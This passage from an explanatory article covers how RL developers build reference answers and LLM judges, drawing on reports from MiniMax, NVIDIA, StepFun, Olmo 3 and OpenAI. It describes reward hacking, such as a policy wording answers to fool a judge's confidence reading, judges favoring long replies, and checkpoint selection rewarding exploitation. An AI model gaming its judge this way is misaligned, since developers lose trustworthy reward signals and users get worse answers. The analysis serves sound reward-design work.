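An invented scale of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 shows what such an exploit could gain. If the judge reads confidence correctly, a hedged answer earns $0.25 + 0.5p$ on average. That is halfway between the averages for a confident answer and an abstention, so hedging is never the best choice. But suppose the policy finds wording that the judge treats as confident when the answer is right and as hedged when it is wrong. The average reward is then

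$$p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.75p,$$

which is more than 0.5 whenever $p$ is above one third. A guess with a 40% chance would earn 0.55, so guessing would pay again.

Under the three-level reward, a hedged answer counts as an abstention whether or not it is right. Reflection chose this partly so that the model wouldn't become too reluctant to offer a tentative answer in other settings. It also told the judge to penalize empty replies and replies that list several answers.

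The training made Beam better at deciding when to answer, but it didn't teach it new facts. Before reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers after longer reasoning to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained after brief reasoning. Afterward, the share was 12%.

### Where other developers get their anchors

Developers choose what to publish, and they have little reason to describe recipes that failed. Their reports are therefore better evidence of what they do than of which method works best.

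MiniMax, a Chinese company, uses a tournament to choose reference answers for open-ended questions. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), several internal and external models answer each question, and the answers go through a quality check. A Swiss-system tournament, which usually matches entries with similar records, then picks the most suitable answer as the reference. In training, a rollout gets a reward of 1 if it is better than the reference, 0 if it is similar and −1 if it is worse.

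A tournament should produce strong anchors, but it can also build the judge's biases into them. If the judge favors long answers, they will tend to win and become the anchors against which rollouts are compared. MiniMax found that its judges did favor long answers, and that more varied training data and deliberately misleading examples often failed to keep this bias from affecting the policy. It therefore monitored reply length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever replies got longer without getting better.

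In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026), the judge compares all pairs of rollouts for a prompt. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), the judge compares every rollout with a fixed anchor, a reply from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. The second project also used new preference data and a retrained judge, and it averaged scores on separate criteria instead of using one overall score. Because of these other changes, the switch shows that NVIDIA found a fixed anchor practical, but not that the anchor improved the results.

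*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, also describes a judge that compares rollouts with a fixed reference. The reward is the judge's confidence that the rollout is better, which is close to the method that saturated for Reflection. The difference may lie in how each company trained its judge. StepFun penalizes its judge in training for reaching the right verdict through faulty reasoning, which raised scores by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark in a 200-step test. It also gives zero reward to any reply with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, even if the reply beats the reference.

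### Filtering the references

For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI took some of its chat references from older fine-tuning data. GPT-4.1 rewrote the prompts for clarity and extracted the reference answers. A 7-billion-parameter model then answered each prompt eight times, and the researchers scored each answer's overlap with the reference using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. They dropped prompts whose average score was below 0.1 or above 0.8.

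The lower limit removes many wrong references, because good answers to the prompt will have little in common with them. It can also remove good references when a prompt allows many different good answers, so the remaining prompts probably have more predictable answers than those in the original set. The upper limit removes prompts that leave the model little to learn.

MiniMax kept a mathematics question only if a strong model answered it correctly at least once but less than 90% of the time. It also dropped true-or-false questions, which a policy can get right by guessing, and turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. Like any filter that drops questions on which every attempt fails, the pass-rate filter can still let through wrong answer keys that match the model's common mistakes.

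Filters can also favor one faulty reference over another. For some of Olmo 3's programming problems, a model wrote both the solution and the tests. The researchers kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and they deleted the tests it failed. This is reasonable if most failures come from bad tests, but if the solution has a bug, it removes the tests that caught the bug.

Reflection used a stricter check for tasks in which Beam had to operate software tools. Where a stored solution was available, replaying it had to earn a reward of 1, and doing nothing had to earn 0. This check reveals disagreements between the solution and the scoring program, but not errors they share. For some questions about long documents, Reflection avoided the problem by starting from a database. It computed the answer with a query and used software to turn the relevant records into documents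 for the model to read.

### References supplied by customers

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a service in which customers provide their own questions, references and scoring rules to train the o4-mini model. OpenAI is winding the service down and has closed it to new users.

In the guide's example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Each training question has a stored verdict of "yes", "no" or "needs review", along with a short explanation. Matching the verdict exactly gives half of the reward. GPT-4o grades the model's explanation for the other half, using both the stored explanation and the policy itself. GPT-4o can therefore check the stored explanation against the policy, but the exact match relies on the stored verdict even when it is wrong.

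OpenAI's *Graders* page advises customers to test whether a judge ranks answers in the same order as experts do. To detect reward hacking, it recommends comparing the judge's scores with expert evaluations of the trained model. It also recommends scores that rise gradually rather than pass-or-fail scores. But on prompts with about 22 criteria each, Reflection got better results by rewarding only replies that met every criterion than by averaging scores across the criteria.

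The service also keeps only the three checkpoints with the highest average reward on the customer's validation questions, which are scored by the same rules as in training. If the policy has learned to exploit the judge, these may be the checkpoints that exploit it most effectively. The guide tells customers to inspect the model's answers before using it, but by then a better, earlier checkpoint may be gone.
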